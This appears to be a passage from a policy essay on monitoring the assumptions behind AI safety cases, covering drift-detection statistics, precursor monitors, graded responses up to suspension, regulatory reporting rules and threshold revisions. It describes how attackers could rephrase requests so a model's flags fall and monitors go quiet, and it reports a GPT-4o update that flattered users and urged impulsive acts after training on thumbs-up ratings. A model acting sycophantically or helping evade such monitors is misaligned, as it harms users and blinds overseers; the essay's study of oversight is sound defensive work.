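For rare events, the approximation gives a higher threshold than necessary. A threshold of 18.4 would produce a false alarm only once in trillions of conversations. A finer calculation shows that a threshold of about 8 is enough to limit false alarms to one in 100 million conversations. With this lower threshold, the test detects the doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000 after a shorter delay of roughly 180,000 conversations. For the doubling from 1 to 2 per million, careful tuning shortens the delay to about 7 million conversations, which is a week for the large service but still almost four years for the small one.

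Two practical problems make detection less reliable. A CUSUM score built to detect a doubling will mostly miss smaller increases, because it tends to rise only if the rate exceeds about 1.44 per 10,000. The company also has to know the normal rate. If it estimates that rate from 100,000 conversations with 10 flags, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000, and the monitor might then raise a false alarm or miss a real doubling.

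### Why precursors matter

When a rate is 100 times lower, the standard approximation gives a delay about 100 times longer, because detection takes about the same number of events. Detecting a doubling takes roughly 95 events, or about 13 with the finer tuning at one per million. Reviewing that many flags takes some time, but if the events are successful attacks, a dozen or more attackers will have succeeded before the alarm. Counting catastrophes is therefore not an acceptable way to detect a rise in them, whatever the threshold.

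A company therefore has to monitor precursors, which are more common and come earlier. For example, if the share of conversations that arrive through a partner's app doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, CUSUM needs about 4,700 conversations to detect the change, which is less than a day's traffic even for the small service. Some conditions can be checked directly, without statistics. For example, the rota shows that two reviewers have left, and a comparison of settings shows that an agent can now send email.

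Test attacks also avoid the problem, because the company decides how many there are. In the illustrative list of monitors for the chatbot, testers make 20 attacks a month, and a single unflagged one sets off the trigger. If the assistant starts missing 10 per cent of attacks, the chance of catching this within a month is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If it starts missing 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent, and the trigger would take an average of five or six months to go off.

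A precursor is useful only while it still predicts the harm. Suppose attackers learn to phrase their requests so that the assistant no longer flags them. Flags would become rarer as the danger grew, and an alarm triggered only by a rise would not go off. The company should therefore treat an unexplained fall in flags as seriously as a rise.

### Tests against a safety case

No published study appears to have tested drift detection against the assumptions of an actual AI safety case. The experiments with X-rays and model interfaces measured whether a test detects a change. None of them started from a written safety argument and tested whether an alarm would come before the argument failed.

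The closest proposal, from conventional engineering, is Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*. They observe that safety cases often take component failure rates from handbooks and assume that the real rates will be similar. In their method, engineers calculate how high each rate could rise before the system missed its safety target, and record this limit in a "safety contract" linked to the part of the argument that depends on it. Software counts failures during operation and marks the contract as broken if the observed rate reaches the limit, so engineers know which part of the argument to revisit.

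Jaradat and Punnekkat illustrate this with driverless vehicles in a factory, but use no data from real ones. Their main example is a control system with an assumed rate of 4 dangerous failures in 10 trillion hours and a limit of about 34 in the same time. Counting events this rare can establish little. A single failure among 1,000 vehicles in a year would give a rate more than 30,000 times the limit, so monitoring amounts to waiting for one failure. To be 90 per cent confident that the rate was below the limit, the operators would need about 77 million vehicle-years without a failure.

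An AI company could run a more informative test on the assumption that staff read each flag within a day (A₂). It could take last year's timestamps, choose a date at random, lengthen every wait after that date by a few per cent a week, and record whether the monitor raised an alarm before waits passed 24 hours. Repeating this with many dates and rates of increase would measure the detection delay and false-alarm rate for one assumption of one safety case. The test would cover only the kinds of slowdown that the testers thought to simulate. If no reviewers left last year, the timestamps would also be a poor guide to how much waits normally vary in a year when several leave.

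## What should happen when an assumption fails?

Suppose the monitor on the chatbot's queue works, and on a Tuesday in October it reports that the oldest unread flag has waited 30 hours. The assumption that staff read each flag within a day (A₂) is now false. Hired attackers needed at least 72 hours to get past the refusals, and the assistant may take 24 hours to flag an attacker. If w is the longest wait in hours, the company still closes the attacker's account with at least

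72 − 24 − w

hours to spare. The margin is 18 hours on Tuesday, and it disappears when the wait reaches 48 hours. Calling in another reviewer is probably enough for now. If the wait reaches 40 hours and keeps growing, the company needs a response that works the same day, and it should have chosen that response before launch.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

The table lists eight possible responses, roughly from mild to severe, with invented examples for the hypothetical company.

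| Response | Effect | A failure that it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Keeps a record for the next review | One flag waits 25 hours over a public holiday |
| Investigate | Finds the cause by a set date | Flags fall by a third and nobody knows why |
| Narrow access | Limits the service to the users and channels that the safety case covers | A partner's app turns out to skip the filters |
| Remove tools | Returns an agent to its tested permissions | The agent has gained access to email |
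| Cut budgets | Returns computing to the tested level | One person's linked accounts exceed the tested number of tokens |
| Require approval | Puts a person in front of irreversible actions | Agents start deleting files in situations that the tests left out |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier version | A new version misses test attacks |
| Suspend | Stops the service | A novice gets serious help with a crime |

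The right response depends on how much of the safety claim rests on the failed assumption and how soon harm could follow. If the filters stop running on a channel where a single answer could do serious harm, software should block the channel at once and people should investigate afterwards. If the cost of an attack is falling towards what a novice can afford, the safety claim is equally at risk, but the company may have weeks to retest and strengthen its safeguards. An agent that gains email access could do harm within minutes, but removing the tool is enough if other software still blocks messages to outside addresses. If thousands of students start using the chatbot for homework, a log entry may be enough until the next review.

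An investigation needs a deadline, because otherwise the service can run unchanged for as long as people keep investigating. The company could decide in advance to close registration after 48 hours unless somebody has shown that the claim still holds. Then anyone who wants to keep registration open has to produce the evidence.

Some responses make a particular failure worse. For example, if reviewers are overworked, requiring approval adds to their queue. For A₂, the company could instead halve the number of messages that each account may send per day. If an attack needs a fixed number of messages, it would then take 144 hours instead of 72, which restores the margin without adding reviewers. The company should test whether attacks do slow down this way, because some attackers may be limited more by thinking time than by messages.

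### Fallbacks for a service that people rely on

Switching off a chatbot can itself cause harm. Someone in distress may be mid-conversation, a hospital may have built the model into its software, and some users will move to a rival with weaker safeguards. A fallback that is safe for one user can also be dangerous if it affects many at once, as happened when Waymo's taxis stalled in San Francisco.

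A fallback for such a service therefore needs its own small safety case. It must take effect before harm occurs, and it must not depend on the assumption that failed. For example, restoring last month's model doesn't help if the problem is a shortage of reviewers. It may also bring back a weakness that attackers have since learned to exploit, so the company would have to retest old versions regularly to keep them usable as fallbacks.

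The best option is often a reduced service. For example, existing customers could keep a version without tools while the company closes registration and blocks the riskiest subjects. Customers who run something critical would need to know about this mode and test it beforehand, as hospitals test their backup generators.

### Weights that nobody can recall

With an open-weight model, the developer can stop offering downloads, publish a warning and release a safer version, but it can't change the copies people already have, so none of the last four responses in the table works on them. The safety case must therefore hold for as long as the model is useful to an attacker, whereas the case for a hosted service has to hold only until the developer can detect a failure and respond.

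A developer can't withdraw a model once its parameters are public, so it has to decide whether the model is safe enough before releasing them, and with a larger margin. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted in 2025 by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. This can mean withholding the parameters at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. A developer could run the model as a hosted service for six months and see which assumptions fail while it can still withdraw the model. The trial would miss some dangers, because users of a hosted service can't retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

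### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), except for the last entry, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

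| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late that night | They change the model's standing instructions, which reduces much of the harm |
| Monday 28 April | They start restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
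| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to follow that day |

OpenAI used two fallbacks. It changed the model's instructions, which was faster and gave users some protection while it replaced the whole model. The replacement took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Before launch, the routine tests and a small user trial had looked good. None of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

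The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured something close to what OpenAI had trained the model to do well on. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward signals, and it also looks at such ratings in its trials. A model that flatters people would therefore do well in both training and the trials.

An assumption about users had also weakened. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm to someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

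The previous version was a reasonable fallback because millions of people had used it, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test for that version either. Afterwards the company added sycophancy tests and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was people's judgement. A trigger based on judgement can catch problems that nobody has learned to measure, but a manager can dismiss it more easily than a number.

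### What existing rules require

The EU Code comes closest to requiring the kind of list that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it covers the models that could pose the most serious risks. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification "would no longer hold", which in a safety case are the ways its assumptions could fail.

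Measure 7.6 requires an update when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Such grounds include one of the listed conditions coming true, more tools or computing, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. Under Measure 4.2, developers must restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary, even if they only foresee that its risk will soon be unacceptable. ModelPlex's prediction monitor similarly intervenes before anything has gone wrong.

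The Code's July 2025 wording leaves two gaps. First, developers must list the conditions, but the Code doesn't explicitly require a monitor and a threshold for each one. Second, the time allowed for an update starts when the developer becomes aware of the problem. Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for eleven months, and under a rule like this, the time before anyone noticed would not have counted toward the deadline. The Code does require monitoring after release, so developers can't simply avoid looking for problems.

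Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework. Anthropic listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026. California's *SB 53* (2025) is a law for developers of the largest models, and its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The table compares when each of the three requires an update or a report.

| Occasion | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
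|---|---|---|---|
| Regular update | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A risk report every three to six months | A yearly review of the safety framework, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New or changed model | Before release, if the developer deliberately changed the model and this undermines the justification | On public release of a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses much greater risks | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model |
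| Change in users, tools or computing | Within a "reasonable" time after the developer becomes aware | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Change in safeguards | As above, if it undermines the justification | Usually in the next risk report | Within 30 days, if it materially changes the framework |
| Serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | No fixed deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

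SB 53 leaves many of these decisions to the developer, whose framework must explain what triggers an update and when a modified model counts as "substantially" modified. The developer must then comply with that framework, and the law provides for civil penalties.

### Do the intervals match the changes?

Half-yearly reports are nearly frequent enough to track slow changes. ChatGPT's users changed a good deal over 18 months, and three or more reports would have covered that period. Prices change faster. If the cost of an attack falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 3.6-fold between two half-yearly reports, for example from $130,000 to about $36,000.

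Anthropic's reports may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A change on the day after that cut-off might not appear in a risk report for almost seven months, even if the company published every report on time.

Other failures happen much faster. A review queue can miss its deadline within a day, and OpenAI's update needed a response within a weekend. Periodic reports are too slow for these failures, which require continuous monitoring and responses that staff can carry out without waiting for a new report. The reports instead let outsiders check whether the monitors exist and what they found.

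More frequent reports can also make tests less careful. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. This is plausible, since two careful rounds a year may reveal more than four rushed ones. But the company extended the deadline after missing it, and others can judge its reason only because it explained the change publicly. Measure 7.6 avoids much of this trade-off by tying updates to events. A new tool or a larger token budget prompts an immediate review, and developers don't have to repeat every test each month.

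### Is a case that keeps changing invalid?

Safety engineers disagree about what frequent revision means. One tradition, seen in the regimes Wilkinson describes, treats the safety case as the regulator's basis for letting a plant operate. On this view, if its writers have to revise the assumptions every month, they evidently did not understand the system when they called it safe, and the people who relied on the case were less protected than they thought. Mitsch and Platzer likewise take frequent alarms as a sign that the model behind a proof is inadequate.

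In the other tradition, a safety case is meant to be revised. Users, tools and attackers change regardless of what developers do, so a case that stays the same for two years probably no longer describes the system accurately. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to update their cases as conditions change, and Denney and Pai recalculate the risk from each new set of measurements.

Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear what a revision changes. If the chatbot company replaces "within a day" in A₂ with "within 36 hours", it only relaxes an assumption that was stricter than necessary. If the company instead finds that skilled attackers need only 30 hours, the old case was wrong. Reviewers who took a full day to read a flag would have closed the account up to 18 hours too late. A new version can fix the argument from now on, but it can't justify the months the service ran without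 a valid one. The company should state how long that period was and look for harm it may have missed, as Anthropic did after it found the gap in its filters for contractors.

The first tradition is right that frequent corrections of this kind are evidence against the authors. If three of a safety case's assumptions are found within a year to have been false from the start, readers should expect a fourth. The next version then needs a wider margin as well as corrections to those three assumptions.

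A similar argument broke out over Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 replaced part of this with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, although readers could easily get the impression that it was binding itself. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

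A right to revise does not settle that complaint, because people who take a job or support a law because of a commitment can't undo their decision when a new version appears. A developer could reduce the problem by stating which parts of a safety case it expects to change and giving notice before it weakens any other part.

### Who may move a trigger

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. The company must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

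Thresholds can change. Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. The research threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In a July revision, Anthropic clarified that this threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed.

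Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A threshold hardly works as a trigger if even a well-informed reviewer can't tell whether it was crossed in July or in November.

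The response was also loosely defined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap, which the policy describes as "no hard commitments". A firmer consequence is that an outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and whose public version omits important information.

In Anthropic's defence, nobody has measured this kind of acceleration before, and a company needs to be able to correct a badly worded threshold. Its changes are also public, unlike the raised alarm setting at Bhopal. A developer could make such corrections easier to trust by reporting results against both the old and the new threshold for a year, so that readers could see whether a revision had turned a failure into a pass.

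### When stopping costs money

Most responses in the table above have a downside for the company, and the people who decide on them are usually also responsible for revenue. Competition adds to the pressure against acting. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that he considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wants to slow it down.

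Companies do sometimes accept the commercial cost of holding back a model. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for a model of that ability, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring, and Amodei said the release could slip further if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Both measures were graded responses to safeguards that had fallen behind. But a delay before release is easier than a withdrawal because no customer depends on the model yet, so it is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a product that already earns billions.

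An outside body could make some of the decisions instead of those who stand to lose from them. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested a law letting a federal centre for AI standards determine when a pause in training is warranted. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. They can see more than readers of a public report, but access alone does not give them the authority to act when a trigger is crossed.

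### Too many alarms

The chatbot's list has seven monitors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, staff would get about 26 false alarms a year, perhaps enough for them to start ignoring real ones.

A graded scheme reduces the burden of responding to alarms without raising every threshold. An uncertain signal leads only to a log entry or a quick check, and a person has to respond urgently only if the signal persists or a second monitor also detects it. The company should also record the outcome of each alarm. A monitor needs a redesign if nine out of ten of its alarms were false, but if most were real, the assumption itself needs attention.

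### Paperwork

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a British inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, is the best-known attack on safety cases. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years before. The review concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire, but the finished document left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In Rushby's terms, they had moved the claim R to the list of assumptions.

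AI companies could make the same mistake. If a service has run for two years without a catastrophe, people may believe it is safe anyway, and a long report can reassure people who never read it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the system's risks, and have people who know the system write them.

Monitoring helps with part of this problem, because a timestamp can show that a document everyone signed is wrong. But monitoring can also turn into paperwork, as NASA's 600 monthly metrics did before the loss of Columbia. The chatbot company could check for this with an unannounced drill. It would hold back one harmless test flag until the 18-hour trigger goes off, then measure how long another reviewer takes to actually start work.
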